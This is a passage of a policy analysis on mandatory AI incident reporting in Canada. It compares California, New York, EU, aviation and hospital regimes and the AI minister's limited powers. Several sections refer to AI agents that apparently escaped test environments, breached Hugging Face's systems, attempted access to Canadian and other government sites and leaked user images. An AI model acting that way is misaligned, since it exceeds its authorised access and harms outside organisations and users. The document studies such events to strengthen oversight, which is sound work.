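The rules could reduce the volume of reports by excluding test incidents, but only once it is established that the model reached nothing outside the test environment. Excluding every test incident would be a bad mistake, because the Hugging Face breach began in a test, and Altman has called it the most severe incident OpenAI has seen.

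Suppose there are 40,000 incidents in six months, and in 1% of them a model used computers outside the company without permission. That is 400 incidents, or about 15 a week. If a tenth of those involved getting past someone's security or changing something on their system, developers would file 40 full reports. They could list the other 360 briefly each quarter and give only totals for the remaining 39,600. These proportions are guesses, but a regulator could replace them with real figures after the first quarter. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic and aggregated reports, with a rapid response only for the most severe events.

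The law would also have to define what counts as a single incident. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 recorded actions in the attack on its systems, and about 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. A developer should file one report for the whole attack, since the actions had a common cause. Without a common definition, two companies' totals might differ only because they count incidents differently.

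In August OpenAI proposed its own trigger, asking California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to cover behaviour that might get past another organisation's security and expose its "confidential information". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the request came in the last days of the state's legislative session. The table compares this wording with California's injury requirement and a simpler test of unauthorised access.

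| Event | Death or injury | Another party's confidential information at risk | Outside computers used without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes |
| German website | No | Probably not | Yes |
| OpenAI's six published cases | None described | None described | Arguably one, the uploaded file |
| Australian health portal | No | Probably | Yes |
| United States government websites | No | Unclear | Attempts reported |
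| Library and Archives Canada | No | Disputed | Apparently attempted |

OpenAI's wording would have covered the Hugging Face breach, so it improves on the present law. Its weakness is the word "confidential". OpenAI describes the Canadian requests as attempts to access public information, so by its account it would have nothing to report, even if an agent had tried to break in to get that information. The wording probably wouldn't cover the German website either, although agents used it for two months without the owner's permission. Unauthorised access is easier to verify, because a developer can check for it in logs without first judging how sensitive the information was or how much the risk of a catastrophe had grown. But a rule based on it would have to define "without permission", since ordinary software visits millions of public web pages without asking anyone.

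### What Canada would have learned without its own duty

Canada learned of the attempts on its library from a private research firm that had found the evidence in another country's web archive. The library was unlikely to notice them on its own. Library and Archives Canada's *Technical strain affecting our search tools* describes automated bots hitting its online services "sometimes hundreds of times per minute". At that rate, 899 requests amount to a few minutes of normal bot traffic.

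Reports filed under other governments' laws might not have helped. California can pass incident reports to its legislature and governor, the American federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't list foreign governments. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU, as Arnold and Llerena note, but only under a confidentiality agreement. Even with one, Ottawa would have received only what developers had told the AI Office, and none of the laws clearly required them to report a failed attempt on a Canadian site.

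Canada's existing privacy law, PIPEDA, might have required OpenAI to report a related event. Mills reports that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online. If any of those users were Canadian and the leak created a real risk of significant harm, OpenAI would have had to tell the Privacy Commissioner and the users. This duty applies even when no human attacker is involved, and HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about British and European data protection law. But PIPEDA covers only personal information, so OpenAI wouldn't have to report under it if an agent broke into a Canadian company and took only its source code.

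If Canada had required developers to report unauthorised access to outside computers, Ottawa could have learned in June that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security could then have told federal departments what to look for in their own logs while the records were still recent. The report might not have mentioned Canada, since OpenAI may not have known which sites its agents had visited. The law could therefore require a developer that discovers an escape to search its records for contact with Canadian systems and notify the owners of those systems. Altman said in September that OpenAI's own review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". A search of this kind would also take time, so the developer should not have to finish it before making the first report.

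## Choosing who receives reports and getting companies to file them

An incident report helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act on it. Reports of AI system incidents go to an emergency office in California, will go to a financial regulator in New York, and are divided between the AI Office and national authorities in the EU. Canada could copy one of these arrangements or choose a minister, an independent commission or a safety institute to receive reports.

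### What each recipient could do

| Recipient | Expertise | Independence | Power to act | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | People and crimes, rarely AI models | High in individual cases | Visits, searches, arrests | Shelving a technical fault because there is no suspect |
| Emergency office (California) | Disasters and cyberattacks | Part of the governor's office | Can review reports and pass them on | Neglect during wildfires and earthquakes |
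| Unit in a financial regulator (New York) | Supervising companies, new to AI | Answers to the head of the regulator | Can make reporting rules | Too few staff |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models | Part of the European Commission | Information requests, fines, withdrawal of a model | Conflict with the Commission's wish for a European AI industry |
| EU national authorities | Safety of particular products | Varies by country | Product recalls | Uneven skill and practice |
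| Minister | Depends on the department | Low | Depends on the statute | Conflict with promoting the industry |
| Independent commission | Has to hire it | High, if ministers can't easily remove members | Depends on the statute | Slow start |
| Safety institute without powers | Testing models | Often part of a ministry | None | Companies ignore its advice |

Police are the obvious recipients of threat reports but are poorly suited to handle most system incidents. If a model gets out of its test environment, there may be nobody to arrest, and a local detachment can't judge whether the developer has fixed the fault.

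In California, developers and members of the public file reports through a confidential online portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A cybersecurity centre is a sensible place to report an agent that has broken into someone's computers, but it's less suited to reports of a model that deceives its developer without affecting anything outside the company.

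New York's office, DIGIT, is very new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that its first full-time employee would be Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. The law takes effect just over three months later. There is some logic in choosing a financial regulator, because its staff are used to supervising companies that understand their own risks far better than any official does. Large frontier developers must pay a proportional share of the office's costs, so it doesn't depend entirely on the state budget.

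EU officials have the strongest powers. The Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, fine it, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. Article 73 gives a national authority seven days to take appropriate measures after it receives a report about a high-risk system. Neither California nor New York sets such a deadline for its officials.

Canada already has a precedent for reporting to a minister. Since December 2019, hospitals have had to report serious drug reactions to the health minister, under Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations* (2019). In practice, staff at Health Canada, the federal health department, read the reports. The arrangement depends on a department with its own experts and a minister whose job doesn't include increasing drug sales. An AI minister who also has to attract AI investment has a reason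 to want bad reports kept quiet. An independent commission avoids that conflict, but it has to find experts whom AI companies would pay much more.

A safety institute without enforcement powers is the weakest recipient for reports of serious incidents, but its lack of powers could be an advantage for near misses. A developer has less to fear from telling a body that can't fine it, and the institute's engineers may understand the fault better than a regulator's lawyers would. A government could therefore send serious incidents to a regulator and near misses to an institute, as long as the institute had to tell the regulator about any continuing danger. Developers should still have one place to file, so that staff dealing with an escaped model don't have to work out which agency is responsible.

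### What happens after a report arrives

Suppose a developer reports that one of its agents broke into a medical supplier's server and may have left software there. An official has to decide within hours whether the danger continues and who else is exposed. The short forms that California and New York require include neither question. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, the emergency office must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public.

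The official will then want more facts, but SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to demand them. New York is better prepared because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires each large developer to name three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving officials' questions, and lets the state's office add follow-up requirements.

The most urgent step is probably to call the supplier, and then to warn other developers whose agents use the same tools. If the agent is still active, someone may also have to make the developer shut it down. Neither state law lets the office that receives the report order a shutdown. Hochul has said that New York could look into an AI "kill switch", and Spangler notes that recent proposals from California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also include one. On 18 November, California also released its next steps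 on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Other governments may also need the report. New York's office can pass it to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which doesn't obviously exclude Canada. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The need is growing because Illinois has become the third state with a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Without a shared channel, the medical supplier's state might not learn of the incident if the developer filed elsewhere.

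Neither California's law nor New York's requires officials to tell a developer what they concluded from its report, or to warn the rest of the industry. This is a mistake, because a company that never hears back will soon treat reporting as a formality. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, a paper about India, suggests giving companies access to anonymised findings from across the industry if they report incidents. This would cost little and give engineers a practical reason to want their company to report.

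### What stays confidential

California exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and whistleblowers' reports from public records requests. The legislature said publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A report might, for example, describe a security flaw that other companies haven't fixed yet. Secrecy may also make developers more candid. But CalMatters (2025) pointed out that even state legislators may receive copies with passages blacked out because a company calls those passages trade secrets.

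Outsiders will have to rely on annual summaries. California's emergency office must produce them "beginning January 1, 2027", and New York's first is due a year later. Both states' summaries will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Aggregation works well for thousands of hospital reports but badly when only a handful of AI companies are reporting. If California's summary lists one loss-of-control incident, readers will either guess which company it was or learn almost nothing. A total of zero could mean that nothing happened, that nothing met the threshold, or that companies didn't file.

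*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents with AI agents, recommends categories broad enough for each to contain enough reports. With so few developers, though, broad categories would hide most of what the public wants to know. It would be better to publish each report's date, company and general type after a delay of perhaps 90 days and keep the technical details secret for longer, but companies might report less if they knew they would be named.

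### Why companies report too little or too much

The simplest reason a company might not report an incident is fear of lawsuits. Suppose a report would add $5 million to a company's expected legal costs because plaintiffs might obtain it. California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, so a company that cared only about money would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, so a chance of just over one in 300 of paying it would make reporting cheaper. Real companies also worry about their reputation, and a jury may punish a cover-up, but California's penalty adds little to those worries.

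Companies also fear exposing their secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where worries about intellectual property led to under-reporting. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that two voluntary incident databases gave people no incentive to report, and that fear of privacy breaches may have discouraged them. A vague reporting threshold makes these problems worse, because if nobody can say exactly what counts as "materially increased catastrophic risk", a lawyer can nearly always find an honest argument for not filing.

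Over-reporting is likely when a law punishes companies only for failing to report, as may be happening with Canadian banks and suspicious payments. A company can even over-report trivial failures while arguing that a serious one didn't qualify. Officials could reduce over-reporting by returning reports that don't explain why an event qualifies, and by publishing the share of each company's reports that turned out to be useful. Fining a company for reporting too much would be riskier, because the company might then withhold a borderline case that mattered.

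### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation is the usual model for getting people to admit mistakes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA collects confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States. NASA can't suspend a pilot's licence, and the FAA, which can, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the pilot reports it promptly. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

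European aviation law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. It also requires removing identifying details from reports and maintaining a "just culture", in which airlines and regulators don't punish people for honest mistakes but still act against gross negligence. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, this shows that a legal duty to report can coexist with protection from punishment for honest mistakes. A government can therefore require AI developers to report incidents and still protect the engineers who admit errors.

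The evidence that this would work for AI is weaker than its supporters tend to imply. Flying became much safer as these schemes grew, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved too. Pilots also have good reason to report a mistake first, because they know a colleague, a controller or a flight recorder may reveal it anyway, whereas an AI developer may be the only one that knows about its mistake. The protection mainly covers individuals, while the laws on AI put the duty to report on companies. Protecting engineers from punishment by their employers seems easy to copy, but it is harder to justify forgiving a company that ran dangerous tests to save time.

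### Mandatory reporting by Canadian hospitals

Canada has tested whether a legal duty produces reports. In 2014, Parliament passed a law named after Vanessa Young, who died in 2000, aged 15, after taking a stomach drug as prescribed. According to Health PEI's *Vanessa's Law*, the federal government's powers under the law include ordering recalls, label changes and further tests. The law also required hospitals to report serious drug reactions and medical device incidents from 16 December 2019.

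The number of drug reports rose quickly. Hospitals filed between 716 and 869 reports of serious reactions a year from 2015 to 2019, and 4,970 in 2020, according to Health Canada's *Evaluation of the Pharmaceutical Drugs Program* (2024). The total then fell to 4,573 in 2021 and 3,884 in 2022, which was still more than four times the 2019 figure. The pandemic began three months after the duty did, so the number might have risen further in normal years. (The evaluation didn't cover devices, for which the effect could be quite different.)

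Hospitals contributed very unevenly to these totals. From 2020 to 2022, Vancouver General Hospital filed 1,149 reports, while a network of four Toronto hospitals filed 38. Differences in patients can hardly explain a gap that large. New Brunswick Health Council's *Analysis finds nearly 50% of hospitals across Canada failed to report* (2023) summarises a news analysis suggesting that many hospitals weren't complying at all.

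*Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals* examined the records of 500 patients at one Quebec City hospital, 125 from each year between 2018 and 2021, and found 302 serious adverse events. The hospital had reported none of them to Health Canada, either before or after the law took effect. The study counted any serious medical problem in a patient taking drugs, so the law may not have covered all 302 events, but that can't easily explain why the hospital reported none.

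Reports also led to little visible action. Health Canada makes about 15 safety recommendations a year, such as a new warning on a label, and hospital reports were the main source for only 0.5% of them, which works out to about one every 13 years. The reports may still have helped to confirm problems that Health Canada first noticed elsewhere. But the number of reports rose almost sixfold in a year while decisions hardly depended on them, so a government shouldn't judge an AI reporting duty by the number of reports alone.

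Busy clinicians also have little time for forms. *Developing and implementing a new health information technology innovation* describes ActionADE, a system in British Columbia that built reporting into the software clinicians already used, which let health authorities automate their reports to Health Canada. According to the paper, earlier experience elsewhere had suggested that mandates and education would have limited success. AI developers could similarly have their monitoring software fill in most of a draft report, although the software would miss some incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite research on AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

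Hospitals mostly report harm from other companies' products, while AI developers would be reporting on their own. Industry filed 96.1% of Canada's serious drug reaction reports in 2019, even though drug makers also report on their own products and might be expected to be more reluctant than hospitals. Drug makers have had a reporting duty for much longer than hospitals, and they need Health Canada's approval to sell each drug, so they have a strong reason to keep its trust. Canada doesn't license AI models, so a reporting duty for AI developers would have to rely more on penalties and inspections.

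### Whistleblowers, audits and the courts

Employees may know about an incident that their company hasn't reported. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and tell the person who made a report each month what the company has done about it.

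The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices an agent on the open internet would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, although other New York law may help. The state's attorney general has publicised a portal for tech workers with information about dangerous AI development, and her office has set up a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

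These laws offer almost no protection to an employee who reports concerns about a user. The OpenAI employees who reportedly wanted to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account could not have relied on SB 53's new protections, because a single shooter doesn't amount to a catastrophic risk under the law and failing to refer a user doesn't breach it. A Canadian law could protect employees who took such a case to a regulator, but not those who gave a user's private messages to a newspaper. It would have trouble protecting staff in San Francisco from dismissal, so it might need to penalise the company's Canadian business instead.

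Audits can find unreported incidents without a whistleblower. An auditor could randomly select 60 events that a developer had rated serious but not reported. If none of the 60 met the reporting threshold, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of the developer's unreported serious events should have been reported. This test covers only events that the developer's staff noticed and rated honestly, so the auditor should also sample the raw logs. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends supporting independent databases to check companies' reports against. Outsiders can find incidents too, as Transluce did when it discovered the attacks on Canada's national library.

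The same paper proposes liability protection or "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses. Credits seem easier to defend. For example, a regulator could halve the penalty for a developer that reported a fault before anyone else found it, but refuse any reduction to a developer that had hidden earlier faults.

Protecting reports in court needs more care. The law could bar plaintiffs from using a report as evidence but still let them obtain the logs and emails behind it and question witnesses. The developer could then write frankly without worrying that a lawyer would read its first guess about the cause to a jury. Victims would lose very little, because the underlying facts would still be available. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, such a rule might have protected a report about ChatGPT's failure, but it wouldn't have kept the chat logs out of court. The rule shouldn't apply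 when the government prosecutes a company for lying in the report.

### Sharing reports between countries

A developer may have to report the same event to the European Union, California and Canada on three different forms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that includes Canada, published a common reporting framework in 2025. The framework has 29 criteria and is meant to be a global benchmark, but it doesn't require companies to report incidents or governments to share reports.

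Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD's questions with the European Commission's template. The Commission asks for details that identify the product, such as a serial number or software version, and leaves the definitive cause to a final report. The OECD asks from the start how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted, and whether the AI caused the harm or only contributed to it. It also asks about a wide range of people and groups who might be affected, whereas the Commission concentrates on users. The OECD's questions would have been more useful for the breach at Hugging Face, because hundreds of agents took part and the victim was another company.

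The framework's main weakness is that its definition of an incident requires actual harm. The OECD has a separate label, "hazard", for events that could plausibly have led to harm. A government that adopted only the definition of an incident would miss failed break-ins.

The OECD also runs a public monitor, but it draws on news reports. In one entry, *AI Chatbot Implicated in Suicide Prompts Canadian Regulatory Response*, an AI-generated explanation classifies a lawsuit's allegation against ChatGPT as an incident. It describes the harm as realised even though it calls the chatbot's role alleged. The monitor can help researchers follow trends, but it can't warn Ottawa about a failure that hasn't reached the press.

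Britain wants governments to go further. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use. As a G20 member, Canada could argue for specific terms, since "disclosure" might mean anything from an annual summary to an urgent warning. An urgent warning would have helped far more in the summer of 2026.

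Under a useful compact, each country would name an office that answers around the clock. A government that receives a report would have to alert any other country whose systems may be affected, within a day if the danger continues. The warning could leave out the developer's name and trade secrets. Governments may still hesitate to tell one another about weaknesses that their own intelligence agencies could exploit, so Canada should still receive reports directly from developers.

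## What Canada's AI minister can do, and what the role lacks

If developers reported incidents directly to Canada, the obvious recipient would be the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. Evan Solomon became the first to hold that post on 13 May 2025. But no law appears to let him demand an incident report. To get what he did from OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, he called meetings, criticised the company in public and threatened legislation.

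### Where the minister's authority comes from

AI policy used to belong to the minister of innovation, science and industry. Prime Minister Mark Carney split that job in 2025, giving industry to Mélanie Joly and AI to Evan Solomon, according to BetaKit's *Mélanie Joly, Evan Solomon to run newly split Industry and Innovation portfolios*. Solomon didn't get a department of his own. The Government of Canada's *Salaries Act* (2018) lets the cabinet designate an existing department to support certain ministers, who may then use its services and delegate their powers to its officials. The Government of Canada's *Order Designating the Department of Industry and the Department of Canadian Heritage* (2025) first gave Solomon the support of both departments. In July 2025 the cabinet replaced it with Canada Gazette's *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister* (2025),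 which left him with only Industry.

This part of the *Salaries Act* concerns relations within the government and gives Solomon no authority over private companies. Apart from the use of staff, it deals mainly with financial powers that other ministers may delegate, such as writing off debts. A power to demand incident reports would have to come from another statute, and the government's behaviour suggests that there isn't one. Solomon's officials spent weeks negotiating for OpenAI's safety protocols, which they probably would not have done if he could have ordered the company to hand them over. Even the data-breach reports required by PIPEDA, the privacy law that Solomon is responsible for updating, go to the Privacy Commissioner.

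The Canadian AI Safety Institute is the body most clearly at the minister's disposal. On 14 April 2026 he told senators that he had instructed it to look at OpenAI's systems and that it "will report back to me", according to the transcript in *Artificial Intelligence* (Senate of Canada, 2026). The institute is fairly small. Its research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, or about $200,000 per project, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). That may be enough for good research, but the institute still needs companies' permission to examine their systems.

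### How ministers divide the work

Several of Solomon's colleagues hold powers that a reporting duty would require. The table shows how the work would probably be divided if the federal government created such a duty.

| Minister | Relevant responsibility | Likely part in a reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Solomon, AI | Privacy law, the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Privacy rules for threat reports, advice on system failures |
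| Gary Anandasangaree, public safety | The RCMP | Police who act on threat reports |
| Sean Fraser, justice | Criminal law, advice on the Charter | Offences, and defending the duty in court |
| Marc Miller, identity and culture | Online harms legislation | Writing a duty to report users |
| David McGuinty, defence | The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Warning the owners of systems that AI agents attack |

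Solomon told the Senate that online harms fell "more or less" under Miller. So although Solomon had questioned OpenAI more publicly than any other minister, Miller was writing the law most likely to bind it. At the end of April, more than two months after the shooting, the government still hadn't decided whether Miller's bill would cover chatbots.

Dividing the work this way makes sense because Solomon shouldn't direct the police, and Fraser's department knows far more about the Charter than an AI ministry would. But each minister can assume that somebody else is dealing with a problem, and system incidents are the most likely to be overlooked. If an AI agent breaks into a government website, the cyber centre can protect the site, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute might be able to explain the agent's behaviour. Neither has an obvious duty to find out whether the developer has fixed the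 fault. Critics of Canada's AI strategy have raised a similar concern about national security, which no single official is responsible for coordinating, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

### The summons and the meeting with Altman

OpenAI's representatives came to Ottawa on 24 February, four days after The Wall Street Journal revealed the banned account. Solomon had summoned them, but a minister's summons is not legally binding, so OpenAI could have refused, although that would have looked terrible two weeks after the shooting.

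Solomon, Anandasangaree, Fraser and Miller attended the meeting. MobileSyrup (2026) quotes Solomon as saying afterwards that he had expected concrete proposals but had heard of no substantial new safety protocols "outside of some changes to their model". Fraser said the problem was how OpenAI assessed whether a threat was credible and imminent. He added that the government would make changes itself if the company didn't change its practice very quickly. OpenAI sent its letter of commitments two days after the meeting.

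Solomon then demanded a meeting with Sam Altman and got one in early March. He told the Senate that he had made five requests, including that OpenAI let the Canadian AI Safety Institute examine its safety protocols. He also objected that OpenAI's system sent its reports to the FBI, and said the company should report directly to local police. *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that, by his own account, he told the company to "protect our children or the hammer comes down".

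Jennifer Raso, a law professor at McGill University, told Global News that calling a company to Ottawa after a mass shooting seemed "too little, too late", and that ministers should treat regulation as their own job. Don Davies, then interim leader of the New Democratic Party, called the government's pace "glacial". Solomon had partly chosen that pace. He said in a 2025 speech that Ottawa would avoid "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", but after the shooting he threatened a kind of law that he had played down a few months earlier.

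Solomon had also promised to question other AI companies. In April he met senior leaders of Anthropic and asked how the company escalates dangerous cases. The more urgent subject was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that the company had shared it only with a selected group instead of releasing it publicly. Senator Claude Carignan asked whether Canadian agencies would get access. Solomon called the talks "very productive" but wouldn't give details, so the public couldn't tell whether Anthropic had promised anything about reporting users to the police. His bargaining position was also weak, because he was asking about Anthropic's safety practices at the same meeting where he wanted its help to protect Canadian banks and institutions.

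### The Canadian AI Safety Institute's review

On 10 April Solomon said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report. "We will get accountability", he promised. Four days later he told senators he would decide what kind of regulation was needed once he had the institute's assessment.

By 30 April Solomon's account had changed. He said the access process wasn't finished and the institute was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", according to iNFOnews' *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*. The talks covered sensitive information about the company's algorithms. When reporters asked how far the institute had got, Solomon said it was "probably a little beyond negotiating the info". His two accounts are compatible if OpenAI had agreed in principle to open its protocols and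 then argued about which documents that included. But people who heard the first account would reasonably have thought officials already had the documents.

Solomon also said on 30 April that the government had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate", because "hard cases make bad laws". He had a point, since Ottawa didn't know how OpenAI decided which users to report, and a threshold written around one killer's account could easily lead to reports on thousands of harmless people. But his position gave OpenAI a lot of influence over the timetable, because the government was waiting for information that only the company had, and the company could take as long as it liked to provide it. A law requiring companies to disclose their referral criteria and totals wouldn't have had to wait for the institute's findings, since its purpose would have been to obtain that sort of information.

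As of early December, neither a finished report from the institute nor any findings appear to be public. Solomon may have received a report privately. If so, ministers could use it, but the members of Parliament studying Bill C-34 couldn't check whether the bill fixes the problems the institute found. The government introduced the bill without publishing any such assessment.

It is also unclear whether a technical institute was the right reviewer. Its staff could test whether ChatGPT still explains to banned users how to avoid detection, which would be very useful. But judging whether OpenAI's reviewers refer the right people to the police takes different skills, closer to those used in forensic psychology and police work. Solomon had asked OpenAI to bring in Canadian mental health and legal experts for its own decisions, and the institute would need similar experts to assess those decisions.

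### What the pressure obtained

The pressure worked faster than Parliament could plausibly have passed a law. OpenAI came to Ottawa with little to offer, but within two days it had made written commitments, including a direct line to Canadian police. Altman took part personally the following week.

Solomon's influence on this is harder to judge. OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria months earlier, and by late February it also faced an angry premier, very bad press and likely lawsuits. It might have made most of the same promises without a summons. Solomon's clearest contribution was the agreement to let a government body look at the protocols, which was also where progress slowed.

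A promise to a minister is hard to enforce. If OpenAI abandoned its new criteria next year, Solomon might not find out. If he did, he could call another meeting, but he couldn't fine the company or ask a judge to enforce the promise. A statutory power doesn't guarantee quick results either. OpenAI is still fighting the British Columbia privacy commissioner's order to produce records, but a court will eventually decide whether it must comply.

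A more basic limit of informal pressure is that the minister cannot summon anyone over an event he does not know about. Solomon learned about the banned account from a newspaper, and Ottawa learned about the apparent attempts to hack the national library from Transluce, both months after the event. Public anger also fades, and a company that has just banned a worrying user in Saskatoon has no reason to fear a summons if nobody has heard of the user. A reporting duty would matter most when the public does not know about an incident.

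### The powers AIDA would have given

The Liberal government had tried to give an earlier minister much stronger powers. It introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The act would have required whoever was responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to notify the minister as soon as feasible if the system's use caused or was likely to cause material harm.

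AIDA would have given the minister powers to act on the notice, none of which Solomon has today. The minister could have ordered a company to hand over records if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could cause harm. If the minister suspected a breach, he or she could have ordered the company to conduct an audit or pay an independent auditor to do it. If a system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered the company to stop using or offering it.

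AIDA probably wouldn't have made OpenAI call the police in June 2025. Any notice would have gone to a minister, and OpenAI could have argued that harm wasn't likely because its reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning. The bill would have made a bigger difference after the shooting. If ChatGPT had counted as a high-impact system, the minister could have ordered OpenAI to produce its referral criteria and the relevant records by a fixed date, instead of relying on an invitation to negotiate.

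The bill was less suited to the break-ins of 2026. It defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an *individual*. The breach at Hugging Face affected a company's data and credentials, so OpenAI could have argued that it fell outside the definition. OpenAI was also testing its agents internally in another country, and a Canadian minister might have struggled to show that the Act applied to the test.

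AIDA also left the criteria for high-impact systems to later regulations. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that critics called the bill vague and said the government had consulted too little before drafting it. In late 2023, the government proposed amendments that would cover general-purpose models and move functions from the minister to an AI and Data Commissioner. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. After taking over the file, Solomon said he would bring back the privacy part of Bill C-27 without its "all-encompassing attempt to regulate AI", paNOW reported.

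### Promoting the industry and policing it

The original bill would have let the industry minister supervise companies that the same minister was supposed to help grow, giving the minister a motive to go easy on them. For example, a report that a new model had broken into a hospital's computers might scare away investors and customers, and the minister would decide how hard to investigate and how much to publish. The commissioner was partly an answer to this objection, which still applies to Solomon's job.

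Solomon's responsibilities show this conflict. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which he introduced, sets a goal of raising the share of Canadian businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and adding nearly $200 billion to the economy. He is also the minister responsible for an agency that promotes economic development in southern Ontario. When Carney created the AI post, researchers and advocacy groups welcomed its separation from the industry portfolio, according to The Hill Times' *Researcher, advocacy group hoping for ‘cabinet co-ordination’ on digital files*. But Solomon still relies on the Department of Industry, so the separation is clearer in cabinet than among the officials who would handle a report.

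A serious incident at Cohere, which the strategy lists among Canada's model makers, would be a better test of whether the conflict matters than the OpenAI case. A Canadian minister loses few votes by criticising an American company after a tragedy, but the government wants to help Canadian AI companies grow and to become an important customer of theirs. A minister with those goals might sincerely believe that a fault was minor when an independent investigator would not.

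Solomon replies that promoting AI depends on protecting people from harm. He told the Senate that people adopt technology "at the speed of trust", and the strategy presents safety as the basis for wider use. A study cited in the strategy supports this view. It found that Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems and that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. A minister who wants those people to use AI has an interest in preventing disasters.

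That reply works better for preventing incidents than for disclosing them, because someone who wants the public to trust AI benefits if a dangerous fault gets fixed, but also if nobody hears about it. The better reply is to give the powers to someone else. At a conference in September, Solomon promised "a regulator with teeth" that could impose "billions of dollars in fines", according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). At the privacy bill's usual maximum of 3% of global revenue, only a company with revenue above about $33 billion could be fined a billion dollars.

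This regulator, the proposed Digital Safety Commission, would handle investigations and fines instead of the minister, but it would still report to him under Bill C-36. AIDA's original bill had a similar weakness, because its commissioner was to be a senior official in the minister's own department. Giving powers to a separate office helps only if the minister can't easily replace the person in charge or underfund the office. A sensible division would have the regulator receive serious reports, decide how to act on them, and promptly send the minister summaries to help in writing policy.

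### The voluntary code and the national strategy

In September 2023, while AIDA was before Parliament, then industry minister François-Philippe Champagne launched a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI as a stopgap. Signatories commit to six outcomes, which AI Governance Tracker lists as safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight, reliability and accountability. The code also asks developers to keep a database of reported incidents. Because the code is voluntary, the minister can't punish a signatory that fails to keep the database or refuses to show it to him.

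The tracker counted 51 signatories in March 2025, including IBM, Cohere and Mastercard. Solomon told the Senate in April 2026 that there were 48. Some organisations may have left, or the two counts may use different rules. Either way, the code hadn't grown much in a year when AI use was spreading quickly. It was also still in place more than a year after the bill it was meant to precede had died.

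Ottawa's advisers disagreed on what should replace it. *Canada's AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported on 11 February, the day after the shooting, that industry groups on the federal AI task force wanted light regulation, while academics wanted laws immediately. The banned user's account was not yet public knowledge, so these positions weren't reactions to it.

The government released the national strategy on 4 June (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). In the first of its six parts, on protection, the government promises new privacy and online safety laws, a certification programme for trustworthy AI products, and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track risks, do research and evaluate models openly. This part mentions "monitoring and reporting on AI incidents" once, as one of several ways to help people judge which systems are safe. None of the actions it lists would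 require developers to report incidents or give an official the job of receiving reports.

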